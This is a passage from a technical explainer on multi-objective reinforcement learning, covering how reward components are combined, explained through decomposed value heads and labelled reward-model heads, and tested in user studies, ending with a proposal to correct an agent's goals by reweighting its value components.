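A weighted sum also depends on the units of each component. If the designers measured the battery in units a hundred times smaller, its values would become −100, −100 and 200. Charging would then win by 202 to −94, even though the robot and its situation had not changed. A battery weight of 0.01 would restore the original ranking. A weight therefore both converts units and expresses priority, so the number alone doesn't show how important the component is meant to be.

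One remedy is to rescale the values before adding them, as van Seijen and colleagues did for Ms. Pac-Man. Another is to use a rule that doesn't depend on units. Strict priority and floors both qualify because neither involves comparing one component with another, though the designer must convert a floor to the same units as its component. Vamplew and colleagues also mention the Nash welfare function, which ranks options by the product of their values. Multiplying one component by 100 multiplies every product by 100, so the ranking stays the same. But the function requires positive values, and most of the robot's options have negative ones.

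Even with sensible units, outcomes do not change in proportion to the weights. If the other two weights stay at 1, the robot drives slowly for any collision weight between 0.6 and 2. Doubling the weight from 0.8 to 1.6 therefore does not change the robot's choice, but moving it slightly below 0.6 or above 2 does. Hayes and colleagues make the same point about a power plant, where doubling the weight on power output need not double the output.

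Some researchers criticise the usual practice of adjusting the weights until the behaviour looks acceptable, because the engineer sees only a few of the possible trade-offs. For example, one study trained a controller for a wet clutch, which has to engage quickly and smoothly, and got acceptable results from a single reward. A later study compared several utility functions and found better controllers. If nobody can state the right trade-off in advance, an agent can learn a set of policies, each best for some trade-off, and a person can choose among them. This works best with few rewards. According to Vamplew and colleagues, most algorithms in the field are efficient only for a small number of rewards, and most studies use two to four.

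### Outcomes that no weights select

Some reasonable compromises are out of reach for a weighted sum. Suppose an agent can obtain one of three outcomes, (10, 0), (0, 10) or (4, 4), where the numbers are the totals for two reward components. With weights of w and 1 − w, the scores are

$$10w,\qquad 10(1-w),\qquad 4$$

Suppose an agent can choose among three outcomes, (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), and picks the one with the highest weighted sum, using non-negative weights that add up to 1. The outcome (4, 4) always scores 4, and at least one of the other two always scores 5 or more, so no weights select (4, 4). With a weight of 0.49 on the first component the agent gets (0, 10), and with 0.51 it gets (10, 0). Yet each of these outcomes is worse than (4, 4) on one component, and many people would prefer (4, 4) if the components were, say, the welfare of two patients.

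On a graph, (4, 4) lies below the straight line that joins the other two points. A compromise of (6, 6) would lie above the line and have the highest weighted sum for any weight between 0.4 and 0.6. The *Pareto front* is the set of options that no other option dominates, and maximizing a weighted sum can miss the parts of it that curve inwards.

The agent could also alternate between (10, 0) and (0, 10), which gives it (5, 5) on average and beats (4, 4) on both components. More generally, Hayes and colleagues report that if only averages matter and the agent may choose its policy at random, mixtures of the policies that are best for some set of weights are enough for any utility function that rises with every component. But the weighted sum still doesn't pick the right mixture. At equal weights, both extremes and all mixtures of them score 5, so the agent has no reason to choose the even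 one.

### Balance on average and balance in every episode

Whether alternating is really better than (4, 4) depends on when the rule applies. With the worst-component rule, the scores are:

| Policy | Worst component of the average outcome | Average of each episode's worst component |
|---|---|---|
| Always (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Alternate between (10, 0) and (0, 10) | 5 | 0 |

In the first column, the utility function is applied after averaging returns over episodes (*scalarised expected returns*, SER). In the second, it is applied to each episode's returns before averaging (*expected scalarised returns*, ESR). The order makes no difference when the utility function is a weighted sum.

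Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter. If the employer is flexible, an early arrival one day makes up for a late one on another, so the average is what counts. But if the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to be good enough by itself. A good average is also of little use to a patient who will undergo a treatment only once. Randomly mixing policies can be unacceptable for other reasons too. For example, a dam controller should not sometimes empty the reservoir at random, even if its average water level is ideal.

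*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) compares all three objectives in one small example, where the utility function ranks outcomes by the product of their two components. The product is 9 for each extreme outcome and 16 for the compromise. An even mixture of the extremes has an average outcome with a product of 25. Maximizing a weighted sum selects an extreme, seeking balance in every episode selects the compromise, and seeking balance on average selects the mixture.

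A third possibility is to apply the rule at every step. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, argue that one problem can require all three. In their simulation, an employer assigns three workers to three tasks with toxic substances each day for 30 days. A worker's dose is the task's toxicity multiplied by one minus the worker's skill, plus some noise. The utility functions treat about 25 a day and 400 a month as the limits. The learned schedules were:

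| When the rule applies | What the schedule does |
|---|---|
| Each day | keeps the workers on the tasks that suit their skill |
| Each month | rotates the workers so that all stay near the monthly limit, sometimes exceeding the daily one |
| To the average over many months | rotates the two more skilled workers and sacrifices the third |
| All three together | gives the least skilled worker the hardest task even more often |

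The daily rule does not limit gradual build-up. The most skilled worker gets about 17.5 a day on the hardest task, which is under the daily limit but adds up to 525 in a month. Mertens and colleagues conclude from the last schedule that the employer needs more workers or better protection. The schedule also has a simpler cause, which is that each utility function adds up the three workers' scores. Good protection for two of them can therefore outweigh serious harm to the third, just as deliveries can outweigh collisions. There was no established algorithm for the combined objective, so the researchers ran a general search method three times, and a better schedule may exist.

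### Why the agent has to remember its rewards

Ordinary Q-learning ignores rewards the agent has already received. This is safe when the separate rewards are summed, because past rewards add the same amount to every option. With other ways of combining them, past rewards can change which option is best.

Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, illustrate this with a two-step example. On the first step, the agent receives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability. On the second, it chooses between the same two rewards. If the goal is to maximize the smaller component of each episode's total, the agent should choose whichever reward it did not receive on the first step, which gives (4, 4) and a score of 4. But the second step looks the same in both cases, so an agent that chooses based only on the current state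 is wrong half the time. Those episodes end with (8, 0) or (0, 8) and score 0, so its average is 2.

An agent that scores total reward by its worst component can't get that score by applying the rule to each reward and adding the results. The rewards (4, 0) and (0, 4) each have a worst component of 0, but their sum, (4, 4), has a worst component of 4. The usual one-step update therefore fails, because it relies on splitting the score into a present part and a future part.

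The standard repair is to add the rewards received so far to the state. The agent in the example then has two different second states, one with (4, 0) in hand and one with (0, 4), and can learn a different action for each. Kim and colleagues also replace the reward at each step with the amount by which it changes the utility F of the running total $R_t$:

$$\tilde r_t=F(R_t+r_t)-F(R_t)$$

Without discounting, and with F set to 0 before the first reward, these amounts add up to the utility of the whole episode. In the example, the first step earns 0, and the second earns 4 for the balancing action and 0 for the other. The agent now has a single reward to add up across steps, so ordinary Q-learning works again.

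The delivery robot's collision floor has the same problem, because its Q-values count only future collisions. A robot that has already lost 2 to collisions today could still choose to drive slowly, with another expected loss of 1. For the floor to hold over the whole day, the robot's state must include the day's losses so far.

Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent that keeps a running total still needs a reward signal after training, while an agent with a summed reward does not. Robots often train with thermal cameras or motion-capture equipment that won't be available when they are in use. A learned model can estimate the missing rewards, but it may predict only averages. In the example, it would predict (2, 2) after the first step, and the agent would again be right only half the time. Suppose the agent can also choose a safe route worth (3, 3) at the start. It should skip that route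 and score 4 if it has the real rewards, but take it and score 3 if it has only the model. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend training the agent with the same reward model that it will use later.

Balancing average rewards across episodes requires a different method. Whether another (10, 0) helps depends on how often the agent gets (0, 10) in its other episodes, and the running total for one episode doesn't include that information. Kim and colleagues instead optimise how often the policy takes each action in each state. The average rewards are a weighted sum of these frequencies, so if the utility function has diminishing returns, any local maximum is also a global one. Their method can apply one utility function within episodes and another to the averages, and it learns from a fixed set of recorded experience.

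### The dispute over a single reward

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) defends starting from a single reward, though the extra machinery these goals require may count against it. The paper proposes that intelligence and related abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Even a reward of 1 for every round pebble collected might lead an agent to learn about tides, use tools and persuade people to help. This claim differs from Sutton's reward hypothesis, which is about whether rewards can represent all goals. But the paper also says that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk, and it treats multi-objective learning as a special case.

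Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a single reward is just the special case of a list of rewards with one entry. This is true of the reward signal, but an agent with a longer list still has to rank its actions, and most multi-objective methods do so with a utility function that returns one number. The disagreement is therefore over whether that number can be the sum of a reward the agent receives at each step.

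Their second argument comes from biology. Animals have separate drives such as hunger and pain, and they need to respond to pain immediately but can go hungry for hours. This is evidence that evolution produced several signals, but a single reward might still produce the same behaviour, because the reward for eating could depend on how hungry the animal is.

The third argument is that weighted sums miss outcomes such as (4, 4). The designer can easily fix this by writing a new reward that is given only for (4, 4). Skalse and Abate show that this fix always works in a narrow sense, since for any policy that picks one fixed action in each state, some single reward makes that policy optimal.

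They consider this test too weak, because training on a hard task rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training might produce. By this stricter standard, they prove that a single reward can reproduce an aggregator's ranking only if a weighted sum of the components gives the same ranking. Strict priority, floors, target counts and the worst-component rule all fail this test, except in trivial cases, such as when one component is always the lowest.

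In the earlier example, the worst-component rule, applied to each component's average, gives 0 to each extreme policy and 5 to an even mixture of the two. No single reward can rank the mixture above both policies, because under any single reward its value is halfway between theirs.

The theorem covers *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. If the state includes the running total, Kim and colleagues' construction provides a single reward for balance in every episode. It can't provide one for balance on average, because the argument about mixtures still applies. So if the state contains enough history, Silver and colleagues are right about many goals that look multi-objective, but not all.

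### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences instead of rewards. They prove that a single Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can represent someone's preferences over possible histories if and only if those preferences meet five conditions:

- *Completeness*: of any two prospects, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
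- *Transitivity*: preferences never go round in a circle.
- *Independence*: a preference for A over B survives when both are mixed with the same chance of C.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference between their values by that step's discount.

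The first four are the standard conditions for maximising expected utility, and the fifth allows the reward to depend only on the latest step. Each non-linear goal violates at least one of them. Bowling and colleagues show that setting a minimum for an expected total can violate both independence and continuity.

Suppose the delivery robot must keep its expected collision value at −2 or above and otherwise maximise deliveries. It prefers Slow to Fast because Fast falls below this minimum. Now suppose it will have to charge 70% of the time whichever it prefers. Using Fast for the other 30% gives an expected collision value of −1.8 and a delivery value of 4.4, while using Slow gives −0.3 and 3.5. Both plans meet the minimum, so the robot now prefers Fast, and this reversal violates independence.

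Whether this is a mistake depends on the purpose of the floor. A company that sets a yearly limit on its fleet's collisions has good reason to accept more of the risk on trips where speed earns the most. But if the floor exists because driving fast is unfair to pedestrians, doing it less often doesn't make it fair, and the designer should bar it altogether. The theorem identifies which goals can be expressed as a single reward, but it doesn't show that the other goals are irrational.

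Strict priority violates continuity, because no number of deliveries can make up for even a tiny extra risk of collision. Some attitudes to risk violate only the fifth condition, and Bowling and colleagues note that adding more history to the state fixes this. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises a more philosophical problem with completeness, pointing out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to reject goals that cannot be compared or measured on a common scale. Separate rewards let designers record such goals without comparing them, but the robot still needs a rule or a person to decide between them when it has to move.

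### What a reward can express and what is safe to optimise

A goal can meet all five conditions and still be dangerous. The pebble reward perfectly expresses the goal of collecting pebbles, but an agent that pursued it without limit would have no reason to protect anything else. Vamplew and colleagues argue that relying on a single reward for very capable systems creates unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour. Their argument doesn't depend on the theorems and has to be tested differently.

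A second reward component for harm to people would cover only the kinds of harm it measures. It would also need a rule such as a minimum allowed value, because in a weighted sum enough pebbles would outweigh the harm. A goal that no single reward can express isn't necessarily safer, as the schedule that sacrificed the third worker shows.

Skalse and Abate describe instructions about what an agent *could* do, such as "always be able to return to the start". In any one known environment, a designer could list the states with no way back and penalise them. But no single reward expresses the instruction in every environment, because those states differ from one environment to another. An agent trained in simulation might therefore follow the reward correctly and still get stuck in a real building, because a door that opened from both sides in the simulator locks behind it.

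## What separate values reveal about an agent's choices

If an agent always takes the action with the highest weighted sum of values, its value heads show all the arithmetic behind each choice. The delivery robot, with every component weight at 1, drives slowly. Its values for deliveries, collisions and the battery are (7, −1, −1) for driving slowly and (10, −6, −1) for driving fast. Driving slowly is 3 worse on deliveries, 5 better on collisions and equal on the battery, so its total is higher by 2.

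### Comparing two actions

Juozapaitis and colleagues call this list of differences a *reward difference explanation* (RDX). With the component weights included, the entry for component i is

$$\Delta_i=w_i\,\big[\,Q_i(s,a_1)-Q_i(s,a_2)\,\big]$$

and their interface draws it as a bar chart, with one bar for each component. The explanation always depends on the alternative. Compared with charging, driving slowly has differences of +5, −1 and −3, so the robot now prefers it because of deliveries, not collisions.

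Three bars are easy to read, but some agents have ten or more. A *minimal sufficient explanation* (MSX) keeps only the bars that settle the comparison. It first adds up everything that counts against the chosen action, then looks for the smallest set of gains that outweighs it:

$$d=\sum_{i:\,\Delta_i<0}|\Delta_i|,\qquad \text{MSX}^+=\text{smallest set of gains with sum}>d$$

For Slow against Fast, d is 3 and the gain of 5 on collisions is enough by itself. A second set lists the losses that made all of those gains necessary. To find it, the program leaves out the smallest gain in MSX⁺ and looks for the fewest losses that outweigh the rest:

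$$v=\sum_{i\in\text{MSX}^+}\Delta_i-\min_{i\in\text{MSX}^+}\Delta_i,\qquad \text{MSX}^-=\text{smallest set of losses with sum}>v$$

Suppose a choice has gains of 6, 4 and 1 and losses of 5, 3 and 0.5. The losses total 8.5, so the gains of 6 and 4 are both needed to outweigh them. Without the gain of 4, the losses of 5 and 3 would outweigh the gain of 6. The explanation therefore shows bars for these four values and omits the gain of 1 and the loss of 0.5.

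Dropping bars can hide useful information. For Slow against Charge, the MSX includes the gain on deliveries and the loss on the battery, but not the extra collision risk of 1. It
 explains the choice correctly, but a safety inspector might have wanted to see the collision bar.

### Strange behaviour with a visible cause

Juozapaitis and colleagues tried these charts on a small grid with cliffs, gold, a monster and two treasures. Directly below the better treasure, an agent with egocentric heads walked into the wall until the episode ended instead of stepping up to reach it. The chart showed that this happened because the treasure head gave similar values to every action, while the gold head predicted extra gold for the three actions that did not end the episode. The gold head's predictions were based on the agent going for the gold, while the treasure head's were based on it taking the treasure.

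So the chart explained the agent's behaviour, but its forecast was false because the agent never fetched the gold. Agents had almost no error in any component when every head was updated using the action the agent itself would take next. Juozapaitis and colleagues also prove that this kind of Q-learning makes every head converge to the correct value when the values are stored in a table. Interpreting the heads requires this guarantee as well as a correct total, since errors in two heads can cancel in the sum.

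The same researchers were also surprised by a Lunar Lander agent that landed safely. They expected the crash penalty to matter most near the pad, but the MSX there contained the rewards for low speed and for closeness to the pad. These are *shaping rewards*, which designers add to guide learning towards the real goal. The rewards for the real goal hardly affected the agent's decisions, there or elsewhere, which was not apparent from its good landings.

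### How much each component matters

A component can have a large value and still have no effect on the choice. One test is to remove a component from the sum and see whether the robot chooses differently:

| Component removed | Fast | Slow | Charge | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | 4 | Slow |
| Battery | 4 | 6 | 2 | Slow |
| Collision | 9 | 6 | 4 | Fast |
| Delivery | −7 | −2 | 2 | Charge |

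MacGlashan and colleagues developed a version of this test for robots whose actions are continuous, such as a speed or a motor force. Ideally, they would train a second agent without the component and measure how far its actions differ from the original's. That is expensive, so their *influence* metric compares two small steps instead. One step changes the action in the direction that raises the total fastest, and the other does the same for the total without component i. The influence is the distance between them:

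$$I_i(s)=\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_a Q(s,\bar a)-\nabla_a Q_{\neg i}(s,\bar a)\big\rVert=\lambda\,|w_i|\,\big\lVert\nabla_a Q_i(s,\bar a)\big\rVert$$

Here ā is the action the policy prefers, λ is the step size, and Q_¬i is the total without component i. The second equality holds because the total is a weighted sum, so subtracting Q_¬i from it leaves only the weighted component i. A component's influence is therefore its weight multiplied by how steeply its value changes with the action.

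Suppose the delivery robot can choose any speed. At its current speed, going slightly faster raises the delivery value at a rate of 4 and lowers the collision value at a rate of 1. The battery value is −50 at every speed. If each value's influence is the size of its rate of change, then deliveries have 80% of the total influence, collisions 20% and the battery 0%. The battery value is the largest of the three in magnitude, but it has no influence because it doesn't change with speed.

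Influence is a local metric. It measures what pulls on small adjustments to the chosen action, not how much is at stake. At the speed with the highest total, the pull towards going faster exactly cancels the pull towards going slower. If only deliveries and collisions depend on speed, each then has an influence of 50%, whether a collision would be minor or disastrous.

MacGlashan and colleagues plotted the influence of each reward over one run of a two-legged walker on hard ground. The reward for moving forward dominated except at two points, where the penalty for falling did. The first was when the walker was about to fall into a pit, and the penalty dominated until it recovered its balance. The second was when it met an obstacle it could not pass. The walker preferred standing still to falling, which suggested that it needed more exploration to find a way over, if one existed.

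They also plotted each reward's influence during training in Lunar Lander. The crash penalty's influence was large at first and then shrank, while the landing reward had almost no influence early on. The shaping rewards for position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout. This agrees with what Juozapaitis and colleagues found in the same task using a different algorithm and chart.

### Finding faults during training

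An engineer can also check each head's predictions against the rewards the agent later receives. This shows which part of a prediction is wrong, whereas a single value would show only that the total is wrong. MacGlashan and colleagues describe three faults they found this way, all in agents trained with SAC-D.

The first was in Lunar Lander. Most heads predicted their rewards well, but near the end of an episode the landing head's prediction stayed flat while the true value rose. The simulator waits many steps after touchdown before it gives the landing reward, and the agent's observations don't change during the wait, so they don't indicate whether the reward is one step away or thirty. The researchers added an input that counted the time since the lander stopped moving, then retrained the landing prediction with and without it. Over the last 25 steps of 200 successful landings, the typical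 error fell from 5.61 to 1.05, and the correlation between prediction and outcome rose from 0.52 to 0.996.

The second fault was that the crash head's value drifted back and forth across 0 once the agent had learned to land. A crash can only subtract points, so this value should never be above 0. Juozapaitis and colleagues had seen much larger positive values on penalty heads in their egocentric lander. They traced these to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, which produced small positive values early in training. Those values grew because each prediction served as a target for others. Nobody would have noticed the error in a single summed value, because that can be positive or negative.

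MacGlashan and colleagues fixed their version by capping the target:

$$y_{\text{crash}}=\min\big(0,\ r_{\text{crash}}+\gamma\,Q_{\text{crash}}(s',a')\big)$$

They also added a training penalty for any crash prediction above 0. The predictions stayed negative, which made them easier to interpret, but the agent didn't land any better. The original problem was most visible when they cut the agent's memory of past experience from a million steps to 20,000.

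The third fault was in the walker, where the falling penalty had far more influence early in training than the reward for moving forward. The forward head predicted almost no reward. An untrained agent falls often and rarely walks, so it soon learns to stand still. The researchers suspected that the penalty was discouraging exploration, so they started its weight at 0.01 and raised it to nearly 1 over about a million updates. With this change, the agents made significantly more forward progress early in training. This is better evidence than a chart alone because it confirmed a prediction about the effect of changing the training.

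### Whether other people can read the charts

The engineers in these examples had built the agents and knew what each reward meant. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested the charts on 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom studied computer science or had taken an AI course. Most had played strategy games. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects each turn. The objects included its own side's forts and towns.

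One of the four groups saw only the game. The second also saw bars for six reward components, the third also saw *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect a prediction, and the fourth saw both bars and maps. At each of 14 decisions, people guessed the agent's next move, then saw the move and any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

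The group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group, which had neither. The groups with only bars or only maps did not score significantly higher than the control group. When the researchers combined groups, people who had seen bars did significantly better than those who had not, while the benefit of maps was only marginally significant.

The two explanations also helped people notice different things. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent tries to maximise its score, 36 had seen bars. Of the 15 who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen maps.

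The agent's heads often predicted heavy losses from damage to friendly forts, even for attacks on enemies, although the trained agent attacked a friend only when it had no other option. This error came from training with Sarsa, which includes exploratory moves in its value estimates. The agent sometimes hit a friend at random while exploring, and the heads still predicted those accidents after the researchers turned exploration off. Eight people noticed the error, all of whom had seen bars showing the predictions, but they were a small minority of the people who saw the bars.

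Describing the agent better did not make people better at predicting its moves. Accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group improved over the session. On two decisions, where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, every group did no better than random guessing. On one of these, everyone who had seen only bars was wrong. That choice depended mainly on the agent's own health, which the bars didn't show.

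At three other decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group, which had neither, did best. Some people with both explanations tried to take everything into account, while people in the control group used a simple rule such as "it attacks the weakest enemy" and were right. The group with both explanations also ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

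### Asking what the agent cares about

In the later paper *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked online participants the narrower question of which of two rewards an agent prioritized. One study, with 127 people after screening, used simulated cars on a motorway. The other, with 159, used Ms. Pac-Man. The agents in each study had different reward weights, so one car gave the most weight to speed and another to staying in the right-hand lane.

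Researchers showed people situations from an agent's behaviour, with or without reward bars, and picked the situations either by how often they occurred or by how much the choice of action mattered. Bars significantly improved people's answers in both studies. Choosing important situations helped only in Ms. Pac-Man, and mainly without bars. Combining bars with important situations did well in some difficult cases. For the fast car, whose two main rewards had similar weights of 8 and 5, 55% of answers were right with bars and important situations, 44% with bars and common situations, and 26% or fewer without bars.

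These results support the charts less strongly than they first seem to. Septon and colleagues suggest that the bars may have been too well suited to the task, since someone asked which reward an agent values most can look for the tallest bar. In Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers also worked out the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which the bars show. The agents had egocentric heads, so someone could read an agent's priorities correctly from the chart and still be wrong about its future.

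*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) used the motorway again and added a second kind of explanation, a short video of what the car did, with a red outline showing where it would have gone if it had taken its second-best action. Each person saw one kind of explanation in one study, and all three kinds that explained single decisions in the other.

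| What people saw | Correct answers, 115 people | Correct answers, 49 people |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of behaviour only | 31% | not tested |
| Video of the alternative | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Video and bars | 64% | 63% |

The video shows what would have happened, and the bars show why the agent preferred one outcome. Together they were significantly better than either alone. But 26 of the 49 people who tried all three ranked the combination last, and one found it too confusing. Confidence and satisfaction hardly differed between the groups, so asking people whether an explanation helped would not have revealed the improvement.

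*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that explanations based on reward may help laypeople, but that more steps are needed before people can act on them. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) teaches by demonstration instead of with numbers, citing earlier work in which people found numerical rewards and costs overwhelming in complex tasks.

### Splitting a value over time

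A value head adds up rewards from different times as well as from different events. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, separate the times instead of the components. Their network has an output for the discounted reward expected at each of the next N steps, and a final output for everything after that:

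$$\Big(\mathbb{E}[r_t],\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[r_{t+1}],\ \dots,\ \gamma^{N-1}\mathbb{E}[r_{t+N-1}],\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge N}\gamma^k r_{t+k}\Big]\Big)$$

These outputs add up to the ordinary Q-value, for the same reason that component values do. In their example, a drone can fly up to a treasure worth 4 or down past four coins worth 1 each, with a discount factor of 0.95:

| Path | Now | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
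|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

The undiscounted rewards are equal, so the drone goes down only because the coins come sooner. Splitting the value by reward component would show the separate values of the coins and the treasure, but not that timing determined the choice.

The first output learns from the reward the agent has just received. Each later output learns from the previous output's discounted prediction for the next state, except the final one, which learns from the last two outputs' discounted predictions for that state combined. Towers and colleagues retrained existing Atari agents this way, which had little effect on their scores and slowed training by about 10%. In Space Invaders, one agent with 40 outputs predicted a reward every eight or nine steps. The nearest rewards appeared as sharp peaks,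 while later ones were spread over several steps because the agent predicted their timing with less certainty.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) also separates the future by time, but it explains actions in terms of their expected outcomes.

People found rewards over time hard to use. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025), 100 people had to identify which of four goals a Ms. Pac-Man agent was pursuing: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

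| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% |
| Expected reward over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

Even the 34.9% accuracy was above chance mainly because of one goal. For the agent that tried to lose a life, 50.5% of answers were right, probably because only that agent expected negative rewards. For the other three goals, people did little better than chance. To tell those goals apart, they would have had to work out which one gives a small reward at almost every step and which gives one occasionally.

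Here too, people who felt very confident about an answer based on the reward chart were right about as often as everyone else, 35.5% of the time. Each agent had only one reward, so the study doesn't test separate components. It does show that people can misread a mathematically exact breakdown and may not notice. User studies are rare in this field. A review cited in the same paper found them in only 16 of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning agents.

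### Reward models with labelled heads

Language model training also uses labelled scores. A *reward model* is a network that scores a response so that training can favour better ones. Some reward models have a head for each of several attributes, such as helpfulness or correctness. These heads grade a finished response and don't predict anything about the future, so they are not value heads. As with value heads, though, their scores may not measure the attributes they are labelled with.

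The usual design, as *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) sets it out, turns the prompt and response into one list of numbers f. Each head then takes its own weighted sum of that list:

$$r_k=\mathbf{w}_k^{\top}f(\text{prompt},\text{response})$$

The heads learn from ratings such as those in HelpSteer2, a 2024 dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. ArmoRM, a reward model from the same year, trains its heads on several existing sets of ratings, and a second network sets the weight of each head based on the prompt.

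A head trained this way predicts the score a rater would give. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) lists some of the scales behind such labels. On the helpfulness scale, 0 means the response completely missed what the user wanted. On the verbosity scale, the middle score means average length, so a higher score isn't a better one. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) defines verbosity as both how many relevant details a response includes and whether it is too long, so a reader who sees only the score can't tell useful detail from padding.

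Raters also respond to features that the label doesn't mention. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared people's impressions of AI responses with measurable features of the text. Longer responses seemed more factual, with a coefficient of 0.09 in the main analysis and 0.16 in another version, while a measure of information density had a coefficient of only 0.01. Responses with lists and headings seemed more helpful, and cautious wording had almost no connection with perceived safety. These associations are small, and longer responses may contain more facts. But if raters mistake length for accuracy, a correctness head will learn the same mistake.

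Mistakes in separate labels aren't necessarily independent. The theory in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* treats each rating as a hidden true score plus an error, and assumes that errors in the attribute ratings are correlated with errors in the overall preference. Someone impressed by a long answer may rate its correctness too highly and also prefer it overall. Agreement between the correctness head and the overall score would then be poor evidence that either is right.

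A better test changes one attribute and leaves the rest of the response alone. *RATE* (2024) does this with rewritten responses, and adjusts for the other things a rewrite changes. Simply comparing responses that have an attribute with responses that don't gave much larger effect estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did. One of the models tested was designed to correct another's preference for long answers. By RATE's estimate, the correction was smaller than it looked, and the new model may have started penalising complexity.

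An engineer could use the same method to test a single head, by making an answer longer without adding facts and checking whether the correctness score rises. For now, the evidence on labelled heads is mostly indirect, because these studies measured raters' impressions and the scores of whole reward models.

### Limits of reading the heads

A value head's output is a prediction, which can be wrong even when the agent performs well, as the landing and crash heads' predictions were. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that people could draw wrong conclusions if they treat these predictions as the truth. Engineers can compare the predictions with real returns, but only for actions the agent takes. If the delivery robot always drives slowly, engineers can't use its daily records to check the −6 predicted for collisions when driving fast, and the explanation for driving slowly depends on that number.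 To check it, they have to make the robot drive fast, at least in simulation.

The label on a head names a source of reward, not a motive. A robot that slows down near people to protect its collision value may be avoiding damage to itself, if that is what the component measures. The size of a value also doesn't measure priority. One of Septon and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man agents weighted all its rewards equally. It concentrated on ordinary pills, worth 1 each, over blue ghosts, worth at least 20, in a maze that has far more pills than ghosts.

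A broad component can hide as much as a summed reward does. If the robot's designers had used a single "customer" component, an action that earned 6 for punctuality and lost 5 for damaged parcels would appear on the chart as +1, with no sign of the damage. In Lunar Lander, Juozapaitis and colleagues had to split the shaping reward into four parts before they could see that speed and distance dominated. Splitting further would reveal more, but each new part adds a prediction for the agent to learn and a bar for people to read.

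All the charts also explain an action only if the values determine it. They do when the agent takes the action with the highest total. In an actor-critic, training only pushes the actor towards actions with high critic values. If the critic gives Slow a total of 5 and Fast a total of 3, but the actor drives fast, the critic's chart explains a choice that the robot didn't make. An engineer can catch this by comparing the actor's choices with the critic's highest totals. But an engineer can't use this check, an RDX or the influence metric with a PPO critic that estimates only the value of the current state.

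## Changing an agent's priorities by changing the weights

In 2021 Steven Byrnes proposed a way to change what a trained agent pursues without retraining it. The agent receives its reward components separately and learns a value for each one by TD learning. When it compares plans, it adds up the values. Its policy, which suggests actions or plans, still learns from a single total, the sum of the components' TD errors. Until someone changes a weight in the sum of values, the agent should behave as it would with one summed reward.

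Byrnes expects that training an advanced agent could take a year or more, so designers who find a mistake in its reward can't start again. They could correct the reward and continue training, but the agent would keep pursuing its old goals for some time. Byrnes compares this delay to driving a car whose wheels turn long after the driver turns the steering wheel, which would be dangerous.

### Why a summed value changes slowly

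TD learning passes a correction back through the agent's predictions one step at a time. Suppose four actions in a row lead to a reward of 1, and the agent has learned that each is worth 1, ignoring discounting. The designers then remove the reward. With a learning rate of 0.5, the values change as follows:

| Trips since the change | First action | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
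| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

After four trips without a reward, the first action has lost only 6% of its value, so the agent will probably set out again. Methods that pass corrections back over several steps at once are faster, but the agent still has to learn from the new reward.

Byrnes gives a human example. If someone suddenly stopped enjoying other people's admiration, they might soon stop telling jokes, because the laughter would no longer please them. But they might go on watching football for months, even if they had become a fan only to fit in with their friends.

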